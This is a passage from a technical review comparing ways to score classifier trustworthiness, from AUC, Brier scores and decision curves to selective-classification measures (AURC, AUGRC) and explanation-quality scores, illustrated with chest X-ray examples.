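Utility in this table is the share of correct predictions, so the last row gives each model's accuracy at its best threshold. Moving the threshold raises the forest's accuracy from 0.731 to 0.744 and logistic regression's from 0.736 to 0.739, so the forest is the better choice only for a user who adjusts the threshold. A further test varied the penalties for the two errors, with a false alarm always penalized twice as heavily as a miss. The forest again had higher utility than logistic regression.

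The comparison also covers three other datasets, on income, company bankruptcy and breast cancer. On the breast cancer data, logistic regression has the highest AUC (0.990, against 0.989 for the forest), but the forest has the highest utility (0.966 against 0.961). Accuracy and the Brier score also favour the forest. AUC, accuracy and the Brier score each rank the model with the highest utility first on three of the four datasets; AUC fails on breast cancer, and the other two fail on housing. Several of these differences are within the margins of error, so the experiments give little reason to prefer AUC to the other two.

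On the bankruptcy data, the forest's AUC is 0.928 and logistic regression's is 0.576, barely better than chance, yet their utilities are 0.971 and 0.968. Few of the companies went bankrupt, so a model that never predicts bankruptcy is nearly always right. If missing a bankruptcy and wrongly predicting one are equally bad, the forest's much better ranking adds almost no utility.

### When the curves cross

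An ROC curve shows how a model's errors change as the threshold moves. It plots the true-positive rate, the share of sick patients the model flags, against the false-positive rate, the share of healthy patients it flags. AUC is the area under this curve. If one model's curve is above another's everywhere, that model is better no matter how harmful a missed case is relative to a false alarm. If the curves cross, the better choice depends on that relative harm.

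Suppose two models each give only a high or a low score. Model A gives a high score to 60% of sick patients and to no healthy ones. Its ROC curve has a corner at a false-positive rate of 0 and a true-positive rate of 0.6, and its AUC is 0.80. Model B gives a high score to every sick patient but also to 30% of healthy ones. Its corner is at a false-positive rate of 0.3 and a true-positive rate of 1.0, and its AUC is 0.85.

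Suppose half the patients are sick and missing a sick patient counts as a loss of 1. The table shows the lowest average loss per patient possible with each model, with treating everyone and treating no one allowed as options.

| Cost of a false alarm | Best loss with A | Best loss with B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.075 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

A is the better model whenever a false alarm is more than 4/3 as harmful as a miss. If a false alarm is five times as harmful, as it might be when a positive result leads to major surgery, the best policy with B is to treat no one. B is then no more useful than having no model, although it has the higher AUC.

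The example is consistent with the theorems. A properly ranked model's curve is never below another's, so when two curves cross, neither model is properly ranked. But the example does show that choosing by AUC can select the less useful model for a decision. Choosing by Brier score, where lower is better, also selects B here. If both models' probabilities are calibrated, A's Brier score is 0.143 and B's is 0.115.

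Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, argues that curves are likely to cross in practice because developers usually compare models of similar quality. He cites a study of ten datasets, only one of which had a classifier whose curve was highest throughout.

### The dispute over AUC

Hand raises the deeper objection that AUC is incoherent, because it weighs the two kinds of error differently for different models. Averaging a model's loss at the best threshold for each c, with one particular weighting of the values of c, gives 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC), where π is the share of positive cases. That weighting depends on the distribution of the model's own scores, so it changes from model to model.

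The change can be large. For model A, the weighting puts 70% on a case where a false alarm is 0.4 times as harmful as a miss, and 30% on a case where only false alarms do harm. For model B, it puts 65% on a case where a false alarm is about 3.3 times as harmful as a miss, and 35% on a case where only misses do harm. But the harm of needless surgery does not depend on which model the hospital uses. Hand compares this to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then deciding who is taller from the numbers alone.

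His alternative, the H measure, uses the same weighting for every model. By default the weighting is symmetric and is highest where the two errors are similarly serious. On a small set of bank customers, he compared a model that used personal details, such as age and number of children, with one that used financial details. The financial model had the higher AUC (0.591 against 0.567) but the lower H (0.035 against 0.038). Both models are weak and the gap in H is tiny, so the example shows only that the two measures can disagree.

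The default weighting was also awkward for rare classes. In *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012), Hand and Christoforos Anagnostopoulos proposed a default that depends on the class sizes. If only one card transaction in 1,000 is fraudulent, the new default gives most weight to cases where missing a fraud is far more serious than a false alarm. They still advise researchers to choose weights for their own problem where they can.

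Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that the incoherence comes from assuming that users always find the best threshold. This is too optimistic, they argue, because many users know nothing of ROC curves, and the best threshold on one dataset may not be the best on the next. Suppose instead that the user picks a case at random and uses its score as the threshold, and that every c is equally likely. The expected loss is then

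2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC) + (π² + (1 − π)²)/2.

This also falls as AUC rises, and the weighting of costs is the same for every model.

The reply shows that AUC has a coherent interpretation, but that interpretation assumes a user who ignores costs when setting the threshold. With equal class sizes, even a perfect ranking has an expected loss of 0.25, entirely because of badly chosen thresholds. A hospital that has thought about the harm of surgery would not set its threshold this way. Vashistha and Farahi cannot easily use this defence, since their definition of trustworthiness assumes that the user chooses the best threshold.

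AUC is easier to justify when capacity is limited. If a radiologist has time to read only a fixed share of the images, whether an image gets read depends on its rank among the others, so different thresholds for different models make sense. In *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure...?* (2012), Hand and Anagnostopoulos accept that AUC is coherent for such tasks when the share is not yet known, but they think it then depends on an assumption about the likely shares that is seldom appropriate. If the share is known, AUC can still mislead. For example, a radiologist who can read 30% of the images would find 60% of the sick patients with model A and about 46% with model B.

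### Scoring only the plausible costs

Doctors rarely know c exactly, but they can often rule out most of its range. Decision curve analysis, a method from medical research, makes use of this by plotting a model's net benefit at each threshold t:

net benefit = TP/n − (t/(1 − t)) × FP/n.

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives among n patients, and t/(1 − t) is the harm of a false alarm relative to that of a miss. If a false alarm is five times as harmful as a miss, treating the patients model A scores highly gives a net benefit of 0.30. Treating those model B scores highly gives 0.50 − 5 × 0.15 = −0.25, which is worse than treating no one.

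Millard and colleagues prove that the model with the higher net benefit at a given threshold always has the lower loss on the Brier curve there. They also suggest adding a second curve for the net benefit that the model could reach with perfect calibration. This helps with the dispute between the two approaches because the upper curve reflects only the model's ranking, while the lower one shows the net benefit of using its probabilities uncorrected. The gap between them is the benefit lost through miscalibration. In their simulated example, recalibration would improve decisions substantially at thresholds between 0.1 and 0.6.

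Flores and colleagues keep the single number but average the loss only over a plausible range of c, from a to b. This average can be computed from two Brier scores. For the first, any stated probability below a is raised to a, and any above b is lowered to b. The second uses the true outcomes in place of the stated probabilities and adjusts them in the same way. Subtracting the second score from the first and dividing by b − a gives the average loss when the two costs sum to 2. Flores and colleagues let the costs sum to 1, which should halve the result, but their formula omits the half. This does not affect the ranking of models. If a hospital knows only that false alarms are between four and six times as costly as misses, the score correctly favours model A, whose loss is 40% of B's throughout that range.

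They tested the idea on breast cancer prevention, where experts disagree about whether the risk threshold for offering the drug tamoxifen should be 1.66%, 2% or 3%. They compared two logistic models with two boosted-tree models, one of them adjusted during training for a threshold of 2%. Over all thresholds, the adjusted model had by far the worst Brier score, at 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. Between 1.66% and 3% it had the best score, at 0.000545 against 0.000662, as expected of a model adjusted for 2%. Its AUC was 0.591, below the 0.606 of the better logistic model, so neither AUC nor the ordinary Brier score would have led a clinic to choose it.

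Such scores are still uncommon. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Among papers that evaluated two-class models, more than half at the two general conferences reported accuracy, while AUC was the most common measure at the health conference. Fewer than 15% used any proper scoring rule.

Restricting the range still leaves some assumptions about costs. Millard and colleagues point out that the Brier score holds the total cost of the two errors constant as the threshold changes, while net benefit holds the cost of a miss constant. Their example is a heart-disease model used to decide whether to advise a change of lifestyle and whether to prescribe statins as well. The statin decision has a higher threshold because statins have side effects and cost more. The total cost could be the same for both decisions only if adding statins did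 nothing to prevent disease. Anyone who wants a single score for both uses has to work out what each error costs in each case and weight the losses accordingly.

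## Scoring how well a model's errors can be flagged

A hospital can tolerate a model's mistakes if it can spot most of them in time to have a radiologist read the image instead. Judging a model this way requires a trust score that ranks predictions from most to least trustworthy, such as the one by Jiang and colleagues, and a single number that measures the quality of the ranking. That measure comes from research on selective classification, in which a model may decline to answer.

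### A ratio of distances

The score of Jiang and colleagues needs labelled training examples and a measure of the distance between inputs. The distance can use the raw data or the features from one of a network's inner layers. The calculation has three steps.

1. Around each training example, find the smallest circle that takes in k examples of the same class, counting the example itself. Drop the fraction α of each class with the largest circles, since these examples lie in sparse regions and may be outliers.
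2. For a new input, measure the distance to the nearest remaining example of the predicted class and to the nearest remaining example of any other class.
3. Divide the distance to the other class by the distance to the predicted class.

A score above 1 means that the predicted class is nearer. The model's confidence plays no part.

Suppose the X-ray model reduces each image to two features, and there are five training images per class:

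- pneumonia: (6, 7), (7, 7), (6, 8), (7, 8) and (2, 3)
- no pneumonia: (1, 1), (2, 1), (1, 2), (2, 2) and (5, 0)

With k = 3 and α = 0.2, filtering removes one image from each class. Eight of the ten images have two others of their class within a distance of 1. The images at (2, 3) and (5, 0) do not, so they are the two removed.

The model predicts pneumonia for a new image at (2, 4). The nearest remaining pneumonia image is at (6, 7), a distance of 5, and the nearest healthy one is at (2, 2), a distance of 2. The score is 2/5 = 0.4, which is a warning that the prediction may be wrong. For an image at (6, 6), the distances are 1 and 5.7, so a prediction of pneumonia scores 5.7/1 = 5.7.

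Without the filter, the pneumonia image at (2, 3) would have been 1 away from the new image at (2, 4), and the score would have been 2 instead of 0.4. The filter has prevented a misleadingly high score if (2, 3) is a healthy patient with the wrong label, but it has removed the only evidence of a rare form of pneumonia if the image shows one.

### What the theorem promises

The main theoretical result, Theorem 4, compares the model with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which achieves the highest possible accuracy by predicting the most probable class for every input. Given enough training data and a margin γ between 0 and 1, the model disagrees with the optimal classifier on inputs that score below about 1 − γ and agrees with it on inputs that score above about 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.2, these limits are 0.8 and 1.25, and the theorem does not cover scores in between. The result holds with high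 probability for all inputs and all classifiers at once.

A prediction can match the optimal classifier's and still be wrong. If 60% of patients whose images have certain features have pneumonia, the optimal prediction for those patients is "pneumonia", which is wrong 40% of the time. A model that makes this prediction may still get a high trust score. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem identifies unreasonable decisions, not errors. This limit matters to the hospital because images that are hard for any classifier are good candidates for a second look. A calibrated model would at least report a confidence of 0.6 for the images in this example.

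The theorem also rests on strong assumptions. The examples of each class must lie near a smooth surface with few dimensions, apart from a share of noise smaller than α. The more important assumption is that whenever an input's distance to the dense region of one class is less than 1 − γ times its distance to that of another, the closer class is the more probable one. This assumption already contains most of the conclusion. The proof adds that the filtered training examples locate the dense regions accurately, at a rate that depends on the dimension of the surface and not on the number of features. The theorem assumes that nearness is a good guide to the class, but whether it is depends on the features.

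### How well the ratio finds errors

Jiang and colleagues tested the ratio on five small public datasets with three types of classifier. They ranked the test cases by score and checked how many of the top-ranked predictions were right at each cut-off. The ratio consistently did better than confidence. On one dataset, of handwritten digits, the ratio's advantage shrank as they trained the network for longer and the network became more accurate.

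On four larger image collections, the ratio brought little or no improvement. It did worst on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and Jiang and colleagues call that outcome "essentially a negative result". They skipped the filter on these collections to save time, but report that filtering did not help.

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared nine scores on six medical datasets, including one of 26,684 chest X-rays labelled for signs of pneumonia. Jiang's ratio did well on four of the datasets but markedly worse on the chest X-rays and on images of kidney cells. In those two datasets, the network's features separated the classes less cleanly, so nearness predicted the class less reliably. None of the nine scores consistently beat plain confidence.

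*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tested a simpler distance score, which flagged errors less well than confidence did. The score was each image's distance from the average of its predicted class, measured on 10,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100. The error AUC, the chance that a random correct prediction gets a higher trust score than a random wrong one, was 0.822 for distance and 0.923 for confidence. Adding distance to a combination of two confidence measures lowered the error AUC from 0.924 to 0.881. The test used a single training run and a cruder measure than Jiang's ratio, so it is weak evidence against the ratio itself.

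Distance-based scores have done better with vision-language models, which can classify an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) tested a score that compares the image with prototypes of each class. Averaged over ten datasets, the score raised CLIP's error AUC from 0.822 to 0.870. For SigLIP, the error AUC rose from 0.936 to 0.984 on flowers but hardly changed on pets. Perhaps the prototypes help most when the written descriptions alone separate the classes poorly.

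The choice of features affects the cut-off as well as the ranking. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* advises setting cut-offs separately for each institution and scanner. If one hospital sends every image with a score below 1.2 to a radiologist, the same cut-off may not suit another hospital.

### From single predictions to a whole model

Once every prediction has a score, the hospital can let the model answer the cases with the highest scores and send the rest to a radiologist. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. The table shows both for the ten X-rays, ranked by confidence. The last column gives the generalized risk, the share of all ten cases that the model answers wrongly.

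| Cases answered | Errors among them | Selective risk | Generalized risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. It usually rises more smoothly on a larger test. Gogulapati's network made 708 errors on 10,000 photographs, but only 8 of them were among the 5,000 most confident predictions and 283 among the 9,000 most confident. Checking the least confident tenth by hand would therefore find 60% of the errors.

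The area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. Lower is better, and the ten X-rays give 0.197. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) recommended AURC as the main measure for all research on detecting a classifier's failures in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. They objected to error AUC because it ignores how many errors there are. A method that makes the classifier less accurate could raise error AUC if the added errors are easy to spot.

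In one comparison on CIFAR-10, ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to estimate confidence, had a better error AUC than Monte Carlo dropout, which averages the outputs of many runs with random parts of the network switched off. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and its area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) was slightly better (0.00523 against 0.00532). Bernhardt and colleagues avoid risk-coverage curves because a more accurate model can look better at flagging errors even when it isn't. Error AUC is the better test of a flagging method, but AURC is also reasonable for a hospital choosing a whole system, because the hospital also cares how many errors there are to flag.

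Jaeger and colleagues also found that no published method beat confidence scores taken directly from the network's output across a realistic range of conditions. Rounding can make confidence look worse at flagging errors than it is. For one highly accurate network on CIFAR-10, the error AUC was 0.859 with the usual 32-bit numbers and 0.949 with 64-bit numbers, because 32-bit rounding turned many different confidences into exactly 1.

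### The weight of one confident error

Two years later, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argued against AURC in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, although Jaeger and Lüth co-wrote the paper. Errors made with high confidence weigh heavily in AURC because they count at almost every level of coverage, and at low coverage they are divided by very few cases. In a test of 10,000 cases, the most confident error adds about 14 times as much to AURC as an error ranked in the middle by confidence.

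AURC can therefore give a better score to a model that is worse in both accuracy and ranking. Suppose model C gets two cases out of ten wrong, the ones it is most and least confident about. Model D gets three wrong, the ones ranked fourth, fifth and sixth from most to least confident, yet it has the better AURC.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| Error AUC | 0.50 | 0.43 |
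| AURC (lower is better) | 0.303 | 0.259 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.100 | 0.165 |

The last row is the replacement that Traub and colleagues propose, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve. It averages the generalized risk instead of the selective risk, so an error's contribution falls by the same amount with each step down the list. With acc for accuracy, it works out as

AUGRC = (1 − error AUC) × acc × (1 − acc) + (1 − acc)²/2.

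This score is half the chance that the more confident of two randomly drawn predictions is wrong. (Traub and colleagues omit the "half" in their verbal description.) It ranges from 0 to 0.5, and improving either accuracy or error AUC always lowers it.

For the ten X-rays, AUGRC is 0.135. A random order would give 0.15 and a perfect one 0.045, so ranking by confidence achieves only a seventh of the possible improvement over random. Measured by AURC, the same ranking achieves 44% of the possible improvement, because the four most confident predictions happen to be right.

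The problem also occurs with real models. Traub and colleagues compared two methods on CIFAR-10, and the one with lower accuracy and poorer ranking scored better on AURC. The other method scored worse because of a few very confident errors on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 methods on five of six datasets.

However, model D, which AURC ranks higher, is sometimes the better choice. A hospital that automated only the three most confident cases in ten would get no errors from D and one from C. Traub and colleagues recommend selective risk for judging a system at a chosen cut-off, and suggest restricting AUGRC to part of the curve when some levels of coverage are irrelevant. Choosing the cut-off is a separate problem, for which conformal prediction and related methods offer statistical guarantees.

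Researchers have not settled on either AURC or AUGRC. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports both, and *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) uses AUGRC to choose between models. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) still describes AURC as a popular summary. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), on scientific reasoning, adds the error rates at 80% and 90% coverage, which are easier for a user to act on.

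### What AUGRC leaves out

AUGRC depends only on the order of the scores, so exaggerating confidence does not improve it, though it can improve NetTrustScore. If the X-ray model reported a confidence of 1.0 for every image, all its predictions would tie. Averaging over the possible orders would give an AUGRC of 0.15, worse than its present 0.135.

But AUGRC, like ordinary AUC, does not penalize a model for exaggerating its confidences if their order stays the same. Bernhardt and colleagues simulated two models with identical predictions, one calibrated and one with all its confidences squeezed between 0.9 and 1. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.02 for the first and 0.45 for the second. Both had an error AUC of 0.82, and because their accuracy was also equal, they had the same AUGRC.

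When accuracy is equal, AUGRC adds nothing to error AUC. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) shows this for two scores computed from the same model's output, which both measures must rank in the same order. When accuracy differs, models with the same AUGRC can suit different uses. A model that is right 90% of the time but has useless flags (an error AUC of 0.5) has an AUGRC of 0.05, as does a model that is right 80% of the time and has an error AUC of 0.81. If a hospital lets the model answer everything, the first makes half as many errors. The second must make fewer errors at some lower levels of coverage, since the averages are equal, so it may suit a hospital with enough radiologists to check many images.

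Both areas also leave out what happens to the cases the model hands over. The thyroid study assigned them to a radiologist and did not count them as correctly diagnosed, a sensible precaution because radiologists make mistakes too.

Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, provide a formula for the whole process. They studied language models that state chemical facts, with a program checking the answers against databases, so their setting is neither classification nor human review, but the arithmetic carries over. If e is the initial error rate, the final error rate is

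e(1 − dr) + (1 − e)fb.

Here d is the share of wrong answers that the check flags, r is the share of flagged wrong answers that correction fixes, f is the share of right answers that the check flags, and b is the share of flagged right answers that correction makes wrong. For molecular formulas, the check flagged 82% of errors and correction fixed 97% of those, which cut the error rate from 22% to about 4%. For formation energies, the check flagged only 19% of errors, and the error rate fell from 31% to 24%.

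Polat and colleagues then added a flag for cases where a model's repeated answers disagreed. This raised the share of formation-energy errors detected to about 94%, but the error rate did not improve, partly because the new flag supplied no correct value. The flag also marked 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's correct answers. A hospital using a flag like that would send nearly every image to the radiologist.

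### Why the average ratio is not a model score

Wong and colleagues average their score for single predictions over the test set. Averaging Jiang's ratio in the same way would not give comparable results for two networks that compute different features, because the ratio depends on how the features are scaled. If the first feature in the two-dimensional example were recorded in millimetres instead of centimetres, the scores of 0.4 and 5.7 would become 0.05 and 40.

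Delaney, Greene and Keane (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Counterfactual Explanations*, gave a digit-reading network pictures of digits and clothing. The average ratio was 1.319 for images that a separate test accepted as similar to the training data and 0.971 for those it rejected. The difference is informative, but a hospital told only that its X-ray model averages 1.3 would not know whether that was good. A few extreme values can also dominate the average, because the ratio is infinite when a new image is identical to a training image of its predicted class.

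Taking logarithms or using the median would reduce the effect of extreme values, but the average would still ignore the true diagnoses in the test set, which is a more serious problem. For any fixed set of features, the classifier with the highest average is the one that always predicts the nearest class, however often it is wrong. If the patient at (2, 4) does have pneumonia, a model that correctly predicts it scores 0.4, while one that misses it scores 2.5. A model that improves on nearest-neighbour classification would therefore lower its average with every such correction.

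The hospital can still use the ratio to rank predictions. It can sort its test cases by the ratio, compare the order with the known diagnoses and compute AUGRC. It should do this separately for each model or site. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) warns that pooling predictions from five separately calibrated versions of a classifier can give an AURC quite different from the average of their individual AURCs, because the same confidence does not mean the same thing in each version.

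## Scoring a model by the quality of its explanations

A model can give the right answer for a bad reason. Comparing its predictions with known diagnoses won't reveal this if the bad reason works just as well in the test set. In the X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied, the hospital was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the test data but has no lasting connection with it.

Pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, is another example. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on the X-ray, so a model can detect many cases by finding the drain. It may then miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) reports that all but one of the models it tested detected pneumothorax better when a drain was visible. Their scores were 0.09 to 0.30 higher on an adjusted version of the area under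 the precision-recall curve, another measure of ranking. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) concludes from such work that high performance alone does not show whether a model has learned clinically relevant features.

A test on images without drains would expose the problem, but someone would first have to suspect the drains. An explanation, meaning a list or map of how much each input feature contributed to a prediction, might expose it without that suspicion. If the map highlights the drain instead of the lung, a radiologist can see that something is wrong.

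This has worked in practice. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, such maps led researchers to suspect that the models were relying on laterality markers, the letters on an X-ray that show which side is left or right. Swapping the markers between a COVID-19 image and a negative one changed the models' predictions much more than swapping random patches of the same size.

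### How LIME and SHAP work

LIME and SHAP are two widely used explanation methods, and both work by removing features and measuring how the model's output changes. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME to help people decide whether to act on a prediction and whether to trust a model in real use.

1. Divide the image into patches and make many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
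2. Run the model on every copy and record the probability of pneumonia.
3. Find the weighted sum of patches that best reproduces these probabilities, giving more importance to copies that are closer to the original.

The weights are the explanation. LIME usually keeps only a few patches so that a person can understand it. For text, LIME removes words instead of patches.

Suppose an X-ray has only two features that matter, a shadow on the lung and a hospital marker in the corner.

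| Features left in the image | Probability of pneumonia |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.20 |
| shadow only | 0.50 |
| marker only | 0.40 |
| both | 0.90 |

If each missing feature halves a copy's importance, LIME gives the shadow a weight of 0.43 and the marker 0.33. The fit is approximate, since the two weights and the fitted constant of 0.11 add up to 0.88, while the model's probability is 0.90.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings according to what each player adds. SHAP adds the features one at a time, records how much each changes the output, and averages each feature's changes over all orders. If the shadow comes first, it adds 0.30 and the marker then adds 0.40. If the marker comes first, it adds 0.20 and the shadow then adds 0.50. The averages are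 0.40 for the shadow and 0.30 for the marker, which add up to the rise from 0.20 to 0.90.

Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the contributions add up to the prediction, a missing feature contributes nothing, and a feature's contribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature matters at least as much in every combination. With 83 features there are about 10²⁵ combinations, so software has to estimate the values from a sample or use faster methods designed for particular kinds of model.

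Both methods require a decision about what "removing" a feature means. Replacing part of an X-ray with a grey patch, a blurred patch or a patch from another patient's X-ray can give different explanations. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every method of this kind depends on such assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

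### Choosing between models with LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was 94% accurate on the test set, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which comes from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism.

They then trained a second classifier after removing many of the words that would not be useful elsewhere. Its test accuracy was lower, at 88.6%, but on web pages about the same two subjects it was 69.0% accurate, compared with 57.3% for the original. Anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the worse model. People recruited online, with no expertise in machine learning, were good at identifying the better one after seeing explanations for a few posts. In another experiment, similar participants improved the original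 classifier by marking words for deletion, which took about 11 minutes in all.

In another test, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. All the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow and none of the huskies did, so the classifier learned to detect snow. Before seeing explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The test had no good classifier for comparison, so the fall in trust could partly reflect a general loss of confidence, though nearly all the students did find the actual fault.

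To judge a whole model, Ribeiro and colleagues select a small, varied set of explanations for a person to read. They do not compute a score from the explanations, which would require a definition of a good explanation.

### Fidelity, stability and alignment

Fidelity is how closely an explanation reflects what the model uses. A common test is to remove the features with the highest weights and measure how far the prediction moves. *CID* (2025) explains that a larger change indicates a better explanation, since removing a feature the model depends on should change the prediction. In the two-feature example, removing the shadow lowers the probability by 0.50 and removing the marker lowers it by 0.40, so an explanation passes if it ranks the shadow first.

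Explanation stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Explanation alignment is how closely the features a model appears to use match those a person would use.

An explanation can have any of these qualities without the others. Suppose a program explained every X-ray by highlighting the same part of the right lung, without running the classifier. Its explanations would be perfectly stable, and radiologists would often agree with them, but they would have no fidelity. Conversely, a faithful explanation of a model that detects hospital markers has poor alignment, which reveals the model's fault. *OpenXAI* (2022), a toolkit with 22 measures of explanation quality, scores fidelity and stability separately.

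In *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026) score a model only by how stable its explanations are. To compute their score, CIES, they add about 3% noise to an input's numerical features, recompute the explanation, and measure the average change as a fraction of the original explanation's size, giving more weight to the most important features. The score is 1 minus this fraction, averaged over 100 test cases. They treat scores above 0.8 as highly credible.

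A model can have a high CIES and still be of little use. In one test by Văduva and colleagues, a random forest predicting which employees would leave a company had a CIES of 0.936 and was 83.7% accurate. But only 16.1% of employees left, so predicting that everyone would stay would have been about as accurate. When the researchers added artificial examples of leavers to the training data, the forest's F1 score, which combines the share of leavers it finds with the share of its predicted leavers who do leave, rose from 0.172 to 0.333. The forest had become better at finding leavers, but its CIES fell to 0.772 and it lost its "credible" rating.

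The score also depends on the explanation method. On the original employee data, the random forest and LightGBM, another model built from decision trees, both scored 0.936 with SHAP. With LIME, the forest scored 0.745 and LightGBM 0.524. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) similarly found LIME and SHAP much less stable than a third method, DeepLIFT, on the same neural network. A stability score therefore describes the combination of a model and an explanation method. Part of the score may reflect the stability of the model's predictions rather than its explanations, since Văduva and colleagues found that the two shared about 52% of their variation when they computed CIES for random forests.

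### Agreement with human reasons

Alignment is closer to the hospital's worry, because it concerns whether the model's reasons are good. *Explanation Alignment* (Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, 2024) proposes averaging alignment over a whole dataset to give one number per model. For each image, it uses two measures to compare a map of the pixels that most affect the prediction with a region that a person would consider relevant.

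- Overlap is the area shared by the highlighted region and the human one, divided by the total area the two cover. If a radiologist marks 100 pixels and the map highlights 80, of which 60 are among the radiologist's, the overlap is 60/120 = 0.5.
- The Pointing Game checks whether the single most important pixel lies in the human region. The model's score is the share of images for which it does.

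Bang and colleagues tested the measures on models with known shortcuts. In the first experiment, they added a coloured square to the corner of images of handwritten digits. One network learned from images in which each digit had its own square colour, and the other from images with randomly coloured squares. In the second experiment, two networks learned to recognise smiles in face photographs. One trained on a balanced set, and the other on a set in which black-haired people were nearly always smiling and blond people nearly always were not. The relevant region was the digit in the first experiment and the mouth in the second.

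| Model | Accuracy with the shortcut present | Accuracy with it removed | Top pixel in relevant region | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, random colours | 98.1% | 98.1% | 69.9% | 0.294 |
| Digits, matching colours | 99.6% | 46.1% | 4.8% | 0.087 |
| Smiles, balanced | 91.8% | 92.4% | 26.3% | 0.175 |
| Smiles, biased | 93.6% | 66.2% | 0% | 0.005 |

In both experiments, a developer who had only the test set with the shortcut would choose the worse model if they selected by accuracy and the better one if they selected by alignment. They would only have to mark where the digit or mouth is, without guessing what the shortcut was. This is good evidence that explanations can provide information that accuracy does not. But the conditions were favourable, because Bang and colleagues placed the coloured square outside the digit so that the maps could separate the two, and hair is also well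 away from the mouth.

It is not obvious from the figures where to set a pass mark. The better digit network's top pixel was outside the digit 30% of the time, although it was never in the coloured square. Blank areas may matter too, since missing ink distinguishes a 3 from an 8. The better smile network's top pixel was outside the mouth 74% of the time, and Bang and colleagues point out that cheeks and eyes are also reasonable places to look for a smile.

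They trained three smile networks on the balanced data to explore this. All three were 92% or 93% accurate, but the first network's top pixel was in the mouth for 84% of images and the second's for only 0.2%. The second network relied more on the nose. If the mouth were the only acceptable region, the second network would look almost as bad as the biased one, even though nothing else suggests a fault. If the whole area of skin were acceptable, all three would score above 99%. The biased network might also score well, because its maps often highlighted eyebrows, whose colour tends to match the hair.

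The person who draws the region therefore strongly influences the score. The choice of map also affects it, as Bang and colleagues found in a survey of 195 image classifiers. A hospital could still use alignment to compare two X-ray models if it used the same regions and the same type of map for both. But it would have to pay radiologists to mark the regions, and the radiologists might disagree about where to draw them.

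### A score from stability and fidelity

Ralinirina and colleagues leave human judgement out and combine stability with fidelity:

T = αR + βF.

R is stability, F is fidelity, and the weights α and β both default to 0.5. They tested this Trust Score on 253 records from 23 regions of Madagascar, using 83 features such as rainfall and rice production to predict one of four levels of chronic malnutrition. They trained a random forest, XGBoost (which also uses decision trees) and a neural network, and explained each model's predictions with SHAP and LIME.

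To find R, they add random noise to an input and recompute the explanation. They rescale the importances in each explanation to add up to 1, measure the difference between the two explanations, and subtract the average difference from 1. To find F, they replace the k most important features with their average values and calculate

F_k = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without the top k features)| / |f(x)|,

where f(x) is the model's output. They then average over k = 3, 5, 10, 41 and 82. The paper's text says that a value near 1 means that removing the top features noticeably shifts the prediction. The formula does the opposite. In the two-feature example, removing the shadow lowers the output from 0.90 to 0.40, so an explanation that ranks the shadow first gets F₁ = 1 − 0.50/0.90 = 0.44. An explanation that ranks an irrelevant patch first gets F₁ = 1, because removing the patch changes nothing.

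The published scores follow from the printed formula, so the error is more than a misprint. For the neural network with SHAP, the five fidelity values average 0.764 and stability is 0.694. The mean of these two numbers is 0.729, which is the published Trust Score. The error changes which explanation method looks better for that network.

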